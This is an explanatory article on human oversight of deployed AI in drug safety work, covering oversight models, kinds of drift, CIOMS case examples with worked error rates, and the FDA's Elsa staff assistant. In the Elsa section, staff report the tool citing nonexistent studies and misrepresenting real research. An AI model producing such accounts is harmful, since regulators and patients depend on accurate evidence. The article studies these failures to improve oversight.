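# Human oversight of AI systems after deployment, as their uses change: drug safety and other safety-critical work

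## What is human oversight of a deployed AI system, and what can drift?

Human oversight of a deployed AI system means watching the system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Developers test a system for a particular task, on a particular kind of input, with particular users in mind. After deployment, any of these can change, and so can the system itself. Drug safety is a good field in which to study this problem because companies and regulators already use AI to process reports of suspected side effects, and a mistake can delay the discovery that a medicine harms people.

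### How drug safety monitoring works

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines already in use or in trials. Trials before approval are usually too small and too short to reveal rare harms, so monitoring goes on for as long as doctors prescribe the medicine. International monitoring grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when a sedative taken in pregnancy caused severe birth defects. In 1968 the World Health Organization set up a programme through which countries share their reports, as CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) recounts. (CIOMS is the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which writes guidance for regulators and drug companies.)

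Drug safety monitoring starts with case reports, each describing a suspected side effect in one patient. Patients, doctors, nurses and pharmacists send them to a national authority or the manufacturer, mostly voluntarily. Companies also find cases in trials and the medical literature, and must report these by law. Under the EU's guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices, a report should have at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. A good report also includes doses and dates, the patient's other medicines and history, the outcome, and a free-text account of what happened, but many reports are incomplete.

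Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, a drug reaction is "serious" if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, results in lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Regulators' guidance adds other medically important events. Seriousness depends on what happened to the patient, not on how bad the symptom felt, so a brief faint that leads to a hospital admission is serious and a violent headache that passes at home is not. A company has 15 days to send a serious report to the EU's database, and 90 days to send a non-serious report from within the EU. If someone files a serious report as non-serious, regulators may see it months late.

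Staff at a company or authority collect each report, sort it by urgency, enter it in a database, check the entry and assess it medically. They then look for signals, which are pieces of information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm that deserves investigation. Sometimes an assessor notices a signal while reading a handful of similar cases. Often a statistical program finds it by comparing proportions. If 3% of the reports on one drug mention liver failure, against 1% of the reports on all other drugs, the "proportional reporting ratio" is 3. An excess like this proves little by itself, since press coverage or the underlying illness can also produce it. Assessors therefore also examine trial data, patient records and laboratory work. If this evidence supports the link, the regulator and the company may change the product information, write to doctors or, in extreme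 cases, take the medicine off the market. Otherwise, they close the signal.

### Who watches, and who can step in

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, distinguish three kinds of human oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed, and that in daily work it acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its legal and social effects, and decide whether, when and for what purpose to use it.

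Suppose a system labels incoming case reports as serious or non-serious. If a case handler confirms each label before the report moves on, the handler is in the loop. If the system files the reports itself while a supervisor inspects samples and can switch it off, the supervisor is on the loop. A head of drug safety who bars the system from handling reports from clinical trials is in command. One department can have all three at once. Because the definition of human-in-the-loop refers to a capability, a case handler who could open every report but opens none still satisfies it, strictly read.

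Other sources define these terms differently. In its summary, CIOMS describes human-on-the-loop as a machine reaching a result by itself, which a human then checks. A case handler who checks every label after the system has assigned it is therefore on the loop by CIOMS's wording but in the loop by the Commission's. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reserves human-on-the-loop for supervisors who intervene only when necessary, and has a further category for systems that run without human input. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) ties the terms to risk, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk and on the loop for low risk. Its low-risk example is a system that processes non-serious adverse events from clinical trials and passes to a person the cases it cannot manage, including those where seriousness is in doubt. But someone or something must first have decided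 that the reports are non-serious, and if software made that decision, the risk is not obviously low.

The phrase "a human in the loop" therefore does not specify who looks at which outputs, or whether they do so before or after the system acts. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), notes that people can exercise judgment at the design stage, in real time or in audits after the decision, and warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

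*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful division than the three labels. It separates the task layer, where users and software do the work, from the oversight layer, where overseers watch that work and correct it. The overseer repeats a cycle of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Each intervention changes the work in the task layer, which the overseer then monitors again.

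User and overseer are roles, and one person may hold both. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist is a user while she reads a scan the tool has marked. She becomes an overseer when she notices that a mark is wrong, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report. Other overseers never see that patient. A clinical safety officer tracks error patterns across many scans, a governance committee may limit the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead may suspend it for some conditions and notify the vendor.

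The same split exists in drug safety, though the phrase "human review" obscures it. A case handler who corrects a wrong label fixes only that report. Unless she tells someone with the authority to retrain or restrict the system, it will probably repeat the mistake. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs enough information and understanding to recognise a problem, and enough authority, time and means to act on it. They write that oversight creates only an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm.

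Their framework came out of an expert seminar, and they tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, applying it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The exercise tested whether the framework is usable, but did not measure whether organisations that adopt it suffer fewer harms.

### Four things that change after deployment

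An AI system *f* assigns the label *f(x)* to a case report with content *x*, whose correct label is *y*. A system that worked well when it was tested can later go wrong because *x*, *y* or *f* changes, or because people start using *f(x)* differently, so an overseer needs to know to look for each of these changes.

**Data drift** is a change in the inputs a system receives, such as the mix of safety reports, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. The COVID-19 pandemic caused this on a large scale, as the number of safety reports rose steeply and a large number of them were about new vaccines. A smaller drift could occur if a company launched a phone app for patients to submit reports. If its system had learned from reports in which doctors write "syncope", it would now receive reports from patients who write that they blacked out in a shop. A faint that leads to a hospital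 admission is still just as serious, but the system may be worse at recognising one.

**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and the correct answer. For example, drug safety staff classify a reaction as expected if the product information already lists it, and as unexpected if it doesn't. If software does this sorting, the correct label for a report of liver injury changes from unexpected to expected when the company adds liver injury to the product information, even though the report itself is the same. A revised medical dictionary or a new reporting rule can have the same effect.

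Usage of "concept drift" also varies. The CIOMS glossary equates it with "model drift" and defines both as any change in a model's performance over time. That definition describes a symptom that data drift can also produce, but the two problems need different repairs. After data drift, a team needs examples of the new kind of report, and its old examples remain correct. After concept drift, some of the old examples have labels that are now wrong, and retraining on them without relabelling teaches the system the old rule again.

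A **changed model** means that *f* itself is different. The vendor may have replaced one version with another, or someone in the department may have rewritten the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each report. For example, a manager who wants shorter case summaries might add a line to the prompt asking for them. If the summaries then leave out that the hospital kept the patient overnight, a reader who relies on them could mark the case non-serious. Some systems keep learning from new data while in use, so the model changes without any release date. Language models that generate text typically give different outputs for the same prompt even when nobody has altered them, so one odd answer doesn't prove that there is a new version.

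**Use drift** is a change in the task, inputs, users or degree of reliance, away from the context of use for which the organisation tested the system. The context of use includes how much the output influences a decision. This matters, for example, in the search for duplicate reports, in which two records describe the same event in the same patient. CIOMS explains that an organisation may flag possible duplicates more broadly if a person will review each pair, but should be more conservative if software will remove them automatically before the statistical search for signals. A department might test the broad setting with human review, find that reviewers nearly always agree, and drop the review. The model and the reports would be unchanged, but false matches that once took a reviewer a minute would now remove real cases from the count, and a weak signal might be lost.

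The kinds of drift can overlap. A department that starts using a system built for medicines on vaccine reports changes its use, which immediately causes data drift. Use drift differs from the other kinds because the evidence for it lies in how the staff work. Comparing this month's reports with last year's would not reveal that the department had dropped the duplicate review, and neither would checking the vendor's version history.

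### An example with numbers

A hypothetical example illustrates an overseer's job. A drug safety department receives 10,000 case reports a month, of which 2,000 are serious. An AI system sorts them, correctly flagging 98% of the serious reports and wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

| | System says serious | System says non-serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually serious | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
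| Actually non-serious | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,360 | 7,640 | 10,000 |

The 98% is the system's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it finds. Its two kinds of error have different consequences. The 400 false alarms go to medical assessors, who spend time reviewing them and can correct the label. The 40 missed reports go into a pile of 7,640 that the department treats as less urgent, where they make up about one report in 191.

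In the table, a report is "actually serious" if its reference label is "serious". The reference label is the answer treated as correct when the system's output is scored. During a test, experts label each report. In routine work, the department sees only the table's bottom row, 2,360 and 7,640, and learns of a missed report when someone rereads it or when more information about the patient arrives.

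Suppose the department now has a reviewer read the non-serious pile, and the reviewer corrects 70% of the missed serious reports he or she reads. This percentage is the catch rate, the share of system errors a reviewer corrects out of those he or she is shown. A reviewer who reads all 7,640 reports corrects 28 of the 40 missed reports and leaves 12. The system and reviewer together then find 1,988 of the 2,000 serious reports, or 99.4%. This assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct label to a wrong one and that the catch rate stays at 70% throughout the pile.

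The catch rate is easy to confuse with the reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who approved every label in the pile unread would be right about 7,600 of the 7,640 reports, or 99.5%, but would have a catch rate of zero. That reviewer would agree with the system on 100% of the pile, while a careful reviewer who corrects 28 labels would agree on 99.6%. A department that recorded only these agreement rates could not tell the careful reviewer from one with strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

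## Where do people check AI in drug safety work?

A drug safety department can use AI at almost every step between receiving a case report and producing the document that a regulator reads. At some steps a person looks at everything the system produces, but this is impossible where the system compares millions of reports with one another, so people see only a small part of those results. Depending on the step, an unnoticed error may waste a few minutes or delay the discovery of a dangerous side effect.

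### The CIOMS report and its default rule

CIOMS gives the fullest public account of these steps in its report on AI in pharmacovigilance. It published the report on 4 December 2025, according to the project's web page, *Working Group XIV*. The working group first met in May 2022, and its member list includes 25 people from drug companies, 18 from regulators, and a few from universities, the World Health Organization and other bodies. Durand (2025), a member from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), reports in the slides *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* that 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft.

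The group had met twice when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It later rebuilt the draft around general principles, because detailed instructions would soon have been out of date. Under the seven principles, organisations should match their precautions to the risk, keep people overseeing the system, test that it works reliably under realistic conditions, disclose when and how they use it, protect personal data, treat groups of patients fairly, and settle who is accountable. The first principle affects how the others are applied, because a system needs more testing, checking and documentation when its errors could do more harm.

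The result is non-binding consensus guidance. The views in it are its authors' sole responsibility and not necessarily those of their employers. A company's legal duties come from legislation and regulators.

CIOMS calls for some human oversight of every process by default. An organisation may run a major or supporting process with no person in or on the loop, but it should justify this with a risk assessment and take measures to limit the risk. The default is fairly easy to meet, since a supervisor who inspects samples is on the loop.

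For the risk assessment, CIOMS points to a method from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that rates how much a decision depends on the system's output and how bad a wrong decision would be. CIOMS compares two errors to show how much the second rating can vary. A missed duplicate usually leaves one surplus record in a very large database, with little or no effect on patients. Late detection of a very serious signal is rare, but can be a public health disaster if many people take the medicine. Suppose two million people a year take a drug that kills one user in 20,000. That is 100 deaths a year, so if a warning would have prevented them, each month of delay means about eight more deaths.

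The report's third appendix describes eight uses of AI. CIOMS warns that the uses predate the guidance and may not follow all of it, so they show what organisations did more than what they should do. They are also not independent evaluations. Hans-Jörg Römming of Merck KGaA and Yauheniya Cherkas of Johnson & Johnson, who are listed first on the extraction and causality studies described below, were both members of the working group.

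### From a letter to a database record

Suppose a pharmacist writes to a drug company about a 71-year-old woman who fainted three days after starting a new blood pressure tablet. The hospital kept her overnight, which makes the case serious.

**Intake.** A letter addressed to the company will probably reach someone who recognises it as a case report. AI matters more when nobody has written to the company. Software can screen medical journals and social media for descriptions of side effects, and staff then read what it selects. If the pharmacist had published the case in a journal and the software had missed the article, staff at later steps would have no record to correct, and the case would be lost unless it reached the company another way.

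**Extraction.** Someone must now copy the facts from the letter into the fields of a database. CIOMS describes a trial in which a pharmaceutical company gave this job to GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. The company first converted its source documents, some of them scans, to a uniform format and removed personal details. It then gave the model a template that listed the facts to extract, with hints about where to find them. Software matched the model's answers to the permitted values of each field. The system also highlighted the extracted key terms on a copy of the source document.

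The company scored the extracted fields against the correct answers. Scores ranged from 85% to 100% for reports from clinical studies, and from 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes, in which a company helps people who take its medicine. There were too few journal articles for a reliable figure. Four experienced professionals also processed a selection of cases, some by hand and some with the fields already filled in. The company estimated that pre-filled fields saved 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. The system extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, of which 2.4 needed correction.

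That is an error rate of about 3.5%, but the average does not show which fields were wrong. Getting the pharmacist's job title wrong matters little, but if the model leaves out the woman's night in hospital, her case may go into the database as non-serious and miss the 15-day deadline. And if the figure of 2.4 comes from the professionals' corrections, it excludes any errors they overlooked.

In this design, a person compares every extracted value with the source. The model stays fixed, and the company tests any new version on a broad set of documents before using it. The intake team is responsible for the checking and the company for the result. The design is a proof of concept, and CIOMS applies its governance framework only to the specification and development stages, leaving deployment and routine use blank.

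AI can also help remove personal details. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of case reports, developed a system that highlights likely names in the free text of British reports. A person can easily judge whether a highlighted word is a name, so the names it misses matter more. In the test set it missed only one full name, which was of Indian origin. One miss proves little, but it is a reason to check whether the system protects some patients' privacy less well than others'.

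**Translation.** If the pharmacist had written in Portuguese, someone would have had to translate the letter before the company's central staff could assess it. CIOMS describes a translation system that a company and its vendor launched in 2021, starting with Portuguese and later adding five more languages. The vendor's translators check every translation, and the system periodically learns from their edits. The company separately checks a sample of the vendor's finished case records.

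The project measures quality with BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a machine's translation resembles good human ones. Within six months the system reached 0.6, which the project treated as the level of a human translator. By the time of the CIOMS report, fewer than 10% of the translations needed correction, and the team was considering checking only samples. But BLEU mostly measures overlapping words and phrases, so a translation that drops "not" can still score well. CIOMS also writes that the translators would immediately detect and correct any failure, but it gives no measurement of how many failures they catch.

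**Coding.** The database needs standard terms, so "blacked out" becomes "syncope" and the tablet's brand name becomes a code for its active substance. AI can propose the codes, and a coder can compare them with the reporter's words. VigiBase uses automated coding for medicine names. If the software picks the wrong substance and nobody notices, the woman's faint is recorded under another drug. The statistics for both medicines are then slightly wrong, and neither medicine's record looks incomplete.

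### Removing duplicates

The woman's doctor may also have reported her faint, perhaps with a slightly different date. The database would then have two records of one event. CIOMS describes how a regulator removes such duplicates from a database of more than 28 million reports, which receives about 8,000 more each day. CIOMS does not name the regulator in the text, but it cites a study of the FDA's database.

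Comparing every report with every other would mean checking about 390 trillion pairs, so the system first applies a rough filter that keeps only pairs with similar patient details and other features. A second program compares the remaining pairs using both the free text and the database fields, and gives each pair two similarity scores. The system links pairs that score above a threshold into networks. These can contain chains in which report A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C concern different patients, so the system then splits the networks into tightly linked groups. Finally, it chooses the most representative report in each group and flags the others as duplicates.

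An early version of the comparison program found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports, and 13% in a set of reports on biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms). Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that really were duplicates, was 95% and 100%. On the second set, then, it was never wrong when it flagged a pair, but it missed most of them. Later versions reached an F-measure above 0.9 in some evaluations. The F-measure combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* in one number:

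*F* = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*)

The early results correspond to *F* scores of about 0.85 and 0.23. An *F* above 0.9 requires both precision and sensitivity to be above roughly 82%, so this was a large improvement, at least on the reports in those evaluations. Medical reviewers then labelled the duplicates in a set of 2,300 reports, and the full system did better on that set than the agency's existing methods.

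People check the AI system's results when they assess a possible signal. The medical reviewer can open a group of duplicates, see which report the system chose to represent it, and choose another. CIOMS concludes that this eliminates any risk for the review of case series. That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewer still has to open the group and notice the mistake.

The statistical search for signals has less protection. Nobody can confirm the system's output on thousands of new reports a day. CIOMS acknowledges that there is no solid quality assurance plan yet, that the assessment of this risk is unfinished, and that nobody has studied how removing duplicates affects the statistics. The agency plans periodic audits. CIOMS describes excluding duplicates from the statistics as part of the design in one place and as still planned in another. If the agency goes ahead, the default rule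 requires a completed risk assessment for this kind of use.

An example with few reports shows why that assessment matters. Suppose a new drug has 200 genuine reports, of which four, or 2%, mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports on other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 2. If the system misses duplicates of two of the liver reports, it counts six among 202 and the ratio rises to about 3. If it wrongly merges the reports of two different liver patients, it counts three among 199 and the ratio falls to about 1.5. CIOMS is probably right that a missed duplicate seldom matters, but a few errors can create a false alarm or hide a real risk when the reaction is rare and the medicine is new.

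Human reviewers also make mistakes when checking for duplicate reports. In an evaluation of another method for finding duplicates, the system ranked two Norwegian reports as the most likely duplicates in the set. The assessors were not convinced, because the ages and dates were close but different and none of the reaction terms matched exactly. But both reports listed the same unusual combination of six drug substances, and the Norwegian regulator confirmed that two doctors at the same hospital had reported the same incident. The assessors had underestimated how unlikely such a match was to occur by chance. If they had been able to overrule the system, their review would have introduced an error.

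### Triage and causality

**Triage.** The department must then decide how urgent the woman's case is. AI can label reports as serious or non-serious, or pick out those an assessor should review first. If it misses a serious case, that case waits with the less urgent reports, like the 40 missed reports in the example above.

CIOMS gives an unpublished but real example of a triage system that labelled some serious cases as non-serious. To find out why, drug safety experts used LIME, a method that estimates which words influenced the label by varying the input and recording how the output changes. The results suggested that the drug's name was influencing the label. The missed cases all concerned medicines sold without a prescription, and the experts concluded that the system had learned to treat such medicines as unlikely to cause serious harm.

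The developers could then choose another model, look for a shortage of serious cases in the training data, or make the system ignore drug names. CIOMS gives no figures, so the example does not show how common such failures are. But each missed case might have looked like an isolated error, and someone had to compare several to see the pattern. LIME provides only a plausible explanation, and CIOMS cautions that such methods cannot guarantee that the system really worked that way.

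If a seriousness classifier starts to miss cases, CIOMS suggests that people review everything it labels non-serious until they have understood and fixed the problem. In the earlier example, that would mean reading 7,640 reports a month. A department that cut staff because of the system may not have enough people to do this.

**Causality assessment.** An assessor next judges whether the tablet caused the faint. The woman may have been dehydrated, or another medicine may have lowered her blood pressure. This judgment helps determine how quickly the company must report the case, so wrongly calling the faint unrelated to the tablet can delay the report.

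Cherkas and colleagues built a model to predict these judgements. They started from a decision tree that they had developed with drug safety physicians. Its questions include whether the product information already lists the reaction and whether the timing is plausible, and it produces a written reason for its conclusion. They used the tree to design a Bayesian network, which links such factors by probabilities and calculates how likely experts are to call the reaction drug-related. The network's inputs also included the patient's medical history, the reporter's opinion and what happened if the patient took the drug again. They trained the network on 50,000 cases and tested it on another 20,000. It performed better than a network whose structure a computer had learned from the same data.

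The model had a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 77.8%, which means the experts agreed with 77.8% of its "related" labels. For every 1,000 drug–reaction pairs that experts had judged related, the model would find 900, miss 100, and label about 257 other pairs as related when the experts had not.

The reference labels in this test were earlier decisions by the company's own medical experts, who had weighed each case as a whole, without a fixed formula. CIOMS notes that assessors often disagree about causality. The 90% therefore measures how well the model reproduces the judgement of one company's experts. If they tended to dismiss a certain kind of reaction, the model would probably do the same. The study used cases from a period when the company had assessed causality consistently, which makes the labels more reliable, but it does not show how the model would perform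 under another company's practice.

CIOMS considers the risk fairly low because the study covered only solicited reports (those a company collects through organised programmes) on marketed medicines. Physicians helped to design the model and review the data. The published study implies that a drug safety expert would make the final decision in later use. Neither the study nor CIOMS sets out a system of quality control that specifies, for instance, how many of the model's "unrelated" answers an expert should reread.

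### Finding signals and reporting them

**Signal detection.** The woman's case is now analysed together with many others. The statistical programs that compare proportions of reports came into use in the late 1990s, and CIOMS counts them as a simple form of AI. Newer systems use more information. For example, VigiBase's predictive model, vigiRank, also uses the quality of the reports and the number of countries they come from. Other software groups reports that describe similar events.

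At this step people mostly check the combinations of drug and reaction that the system has flagged. They read the cases behind a combination and discard it if they find a better explanation. A false alarm wastes their time. But if the system fails to flag fainting with the new tablet, people may have no reason to read those cases together, and more patients will take the drug without a warning.

The FDA's Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) brings together case reports, product labels and medical literature for reviewers, and highlights the relevant passages of each report in colour. Another component identifies reports with enough information to assess properly and shows why it selected them. The reviewer still makes the decision. Highlighting makes it easy to verify what the system found, but a hurried reviewer who reads only the highlighted text will miss anything the system failed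 to mark.

Researchers have also tried to automate the dismissal of false alarms. In a proof-of-concept study of the migraine medicine galcanezumab, software searched for other drugs the patients had taken that could explain their reactions. It dismissed 13% to 20% of the statistical signals, depending on the comparison drug. Medical experts validated the output by hand, and the researchers wanted further tests before anyone relied on it. If a department stopped reviewing the dismissed signals, it would be hard to discover one that had been dismissed by mistake.

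**Queries and summaries.** Suppose the statistics flag the tablet, and an assessor wants to retrieve all cases of fainting in patients over 65 and write a summary for a regulator. In one experiment, GPT-4 translated such requests from ordinary English into database queries. It passed 8.3% of the tests when given only a description of the database's structure, and 78.3% when given a document explaining what the data meant in practice.

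More than a fifth of the queries still failed. A query that runs but retrieves the wrong patients is more dangerous than one that produces an error message, because the result looks normal. The tool is meant for people who cannot write queries themselves, so they will find it hard to spot a faulty one. A department could have a specialist check the query, or it could compare the results with cases it already knows.

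One member organisation of the working group used OpenAI's models to build a system that searches hundreds of thousands of internal safety documents and answers questions with a summary and references. Users checked the answers against the documents and reported that they were accurate, but nobody collected formal measurements. The company hopes to use the system later for periodic safety reports to regulators. A reader can find a false statement by following the references. It is much harder to notice that the system left out an important study, because the reader must already know of the study or repeat the search. If nobody notices the omission, the regulator may judge the medicine on incomplete evidence.

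### Which systems are in routine use?

Much of the published work on AI in drug safety describes experiments, but CIOMS lists systems that organisations have adopted for routine work and described publicly. The table combines that list with the examples above.

| Task | Organisation or database | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Screening medical literature | EMA; Lareb, the Dutch monitoring centre | Routine use |
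| Coding names of medicines | VigiBase | Routine use |
| Finding duplicates | VigiBase; FDA | Routine use; at the FDA, a newer system is live but its rollout is incomplete |
| Triage of case reports | Swedish Medical Products Agency; some companies | Routine use |
| Signal detection with predictive models | VigiBase; Lareb | Routine use |
| Grouping similar reports | VigiBase | Routine use |
| Translation | One company and its vendor | In use since 2021, by their own account |
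| Searching internal safety documents | One company | Early use, without formal measurements |
| Extraction with GPT-4 | One company | Proof of concept |
| Causality assessment | One company | Research study |
| Dismissing false signals | Public FDA data | Proof of concept |
| Writing database queries | Company researchers | Proof of concept |

A system is listed as in routine use if an organisation relies on it, whether or not it works well or anyone checks it carefully. The best-documented systems mostly help people organise information or direct their attention. The language models in the lower half of the table could take over more of the reading and writing, but there is less evidence for them.

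Drug companies may have deployed much more than this. CIOMS notes that they may rely largely on software from vendors, who do not describe it publicly. To assess a vendor's claim that its product processes case reports accurately, outsiders need to know the test set, the reference labels and how much people still had to correct.

The EMA falls in between. It also uses software to find duplicates in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of case reports, although CIOMS's source for this is a personal communication. The agency has described several of its AI systems in a report on its own work, but they do not yet have separate scientific publications. The trade press has claimed that the EMA rolled out new AI for signal detection in the second quarter of 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Durand's slides from an EMA forum on signal detection in November 2025 do not announce such a system, but they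 concern the CIOMS report and predate the supposed launch. "AI signal detection" could mean anything from a revised statistical formula to a language model that reads case reports, and these would need very different human checks.

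## How does a system's use move beyond what was tested?

A department usually approves an AI system once, for the work planned at the time. That work then changes in small steps, most of which look like ordinary business decisions about products, suppliers or staffing, so the system can end up being used for something new without anyone deciding that it should be.

### Routes away from the tested use

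A system can start to receive reports about a population or product it wasn't tested on. Suppose the drug safety department in the earlier example tested its triage system on reports about medicines for adults, and the company then buys a firm that makes children's vaccines. The board approves the purchase, and IT staff connect the new firm's mailbox to the existing queue. Neither has a reason to ask what kind of reports the triage system learned from. The system labels the new reports without an error message, because a report about a feverish infant has the same fields as any other.

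Even a careful buyer may struggle to find out who a system is suitable for. Regulators do not routinely publish the target population of a radiology AI tool, and for 41% of devices it is unclear whether they are appropriate for children, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). The College, which sets professional standards for British radiologists, therefore tells hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor.

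Reports from new sources and in new languages reach a system in a similar way. CIOMS lists phone and web apps for direct reporting of side effects among the technologies that are changing pharmacovigilance. A team that launches such an app wants to make reporting easier for patients, and may not know that software sorts the reports afterwards. A local office might stop translating its Spanish letters because the central system seems to handle Spanish.

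Staff also find new tasks for a tool they already have. Someone who uses it to summarise case reports may ask it whether the medicine caused the reaction, get a sensible answer, and pass the prompt on to colleagues. The department's tests of the summaries provide little evidence of whether these answers are reliable. A good summary repeats what the report contains, but a judgement about causality may depend on something the report leaves out, such as whether the patient was dehydrated.

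A system's output can gain influence even when its task stays the same. Suppose a system proposes a label and a case handler decides whether to use it. After the proposals have been nearly always right for months, a manager makes the proposed label the default, and staff at the next step read it as the handler's decision. One drug manufacturer went as far as treating AI output as finished documents when it should have treated it as drafts. Eglovitch reports in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) that the FDA criticised the company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, for relying too heavily on AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records, without adequate quality control.

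Finally, reviewers may spend less time on each item. A person who gives two minutes to each of the 7,640 reports in the non-serious pile needs about 255 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. At 30 seconds each, the reports take about 64 hours. If a colleague leaves or the number of reports grows, the reviewer can keep up by reading faster. The written procedure doesn't change, and the records still show that a person reviewed every report. But if the department approved the system on the assumption that someone would read each report properly, it has not assessed the system as it now runs.

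### A child's scan in a queue for adults

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case in which staff relied on a tool for patients it did not cover. The College calls the case a hypothetical illustration in one place and an anonymised clinical example in another, so it is better read as a realistic scenario than as a documented event.

The emergency department of a general hospital used an AI tool to move abnormal CT scans of the head to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull had a scan. The tool was not approved for children or designed to assess their scans, so it did not move this one up. The radiographer who took the scan noticed the abnormality but did not alert anyone, assuming the tool would. The radiologist came across the scan several hours later.

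The harm was the delay. Nobody misread the scan, although the College's title for the case refers to misdiagnosis. The delay happened partly because adults and children were on the same list, where it was hard to tell them apart, and because staff did not know the tool's limits. The radiographer had the information that needed to be passed on, and without the tool might well have phoned the radiologist. The hospital had installed the tool to speed up urgent cases, but it weakened an existing safeguard for a patient it could not help.

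The hospital reported the event internally and discussed it at governance meetings. It kept the tool for adults and changed its reporting system so that every child's head scan goes to the top of the list. This protects children even if new staff don't know the tool's limits, though some adults will wait slightly longer behind children with normal scans. The College also suggests that radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist, or check that the tool has given the scan the right priority.

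In 2021 the American College of Radiology wrote to the FDA about AI tools whose developers had not validated them for children. In 2022 it warned the public about an AI tool that had failed to detect bleeding in a child's skull.

### Why language models make drift easier

A conventional triage classifier takes a case report and returns one of two labels. To make it judge causality as well, someone has to collect examples, train a new model and connect it to the database. That work needs a budget and a project, so a manager has several chances to ask whether anyone has tested the result.

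With a general-purpose language model, a user can make the same change by typing one sentence. The model accepts reports on any product, in many languages, and its answer reads well whether or not it is right. The user may not think of this as a change, since the program and the login are the same. A department can test a classifier on a few thousand labelled reports and have a fair idea of how it will behave on similar ones, but it cannot test a language model on every question staff might ask.

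### Elsa, the FDA's staff assistant

The FDA offered such a tool, Elsa, to its whole staff on 2 June 2025. In the launch announcement, the agency described it as a language model that helps with reading, writing and summarising. Elsa could summarise adverse events to support safety assessments, compare product labels and write code for databases. Staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to pick out sites for inspection. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, said that developers would add capabilities as they learned how employees used the tool. That is a sensible way to develop office software, but a context of use requires the opposite order, in which an organisation defines and tests a task before people rely on the tool for it.

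Al-Faruque reported in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (2025) that Elsa's screen carried a disclaimer that it was an assistive tool, not a decision maker, and that users should verify its responses. Two senior officials told Al-Faruque that Elsa had named the wrong FDA commissioner because its information ended in April 2024. A reviewer was happier with Elsa, having uploaded test reports, asked about their contents, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes.

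Later that month, Walsh gave an explanation that fits both experiences, as the trade publication Regulatory Focus reported in *FDA* (2025). Walsh said that Elsa cannot hallucinate, or invent information, when staff use it with a document library, because it has to cite the documents, but that it can when they use the ordinary chat without a library. The first claim is too strong, because a citation lets a reader find the source but does not guarantee that the summary represents it correctly. An employee can also move from the safer use to the riskier one by asking the next question without a document.

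Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounts interviews that CNN published in July 2025 with six current and former FDA employees about Elsa, the agency's AI tool. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries. Three said it cited nonexistent studies and misrepresented real research. It also gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as how many drugs in a certain class are approved for children. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. A shorter version of the story on NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) adds that Elsa could not open many documents relevant to judging the safety and effectiveness of products under review.

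Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff were free not to use Elsa, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. The FDA conceded that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models, but a spokesman accused CNN of taking information out of context and of relying on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. He did not answer when Gizmodo asked what was inaccurate. The interviews are good evidence that such errors occurred, but six people are too few to establish how often. None of the reports traces a wrong regulatory decision to Elsa.

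Elsa's use has since expanded to answering freedom of information requests, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026). It helps determine, for example, whether a company has publicly acknowledged an application, which disclosure experts used to do by hand. The underlying model also changed from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to Athni's *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* dates a change of model to March 2026. Employees who had learned from experience which of the old model's answers to trust had to learn this again for the new one.

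Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026. According to the FDA's announcement, staff can now build custom agents, analyse data and search the web through a secure feature, although the agency says Elsa is not connected to the internet. A year earlier, Walsh had doubted that Elsa would ever have real-time internet access. The FDA has also merged more than 40 sources of application data into one platform, HALO, and has begun to connect Elsa to it, so staff can query the data without uploading documents. This could solve the problem of missing documents, but users no longer choose every document Elsa draws on, which makes an omission even harder to notice.

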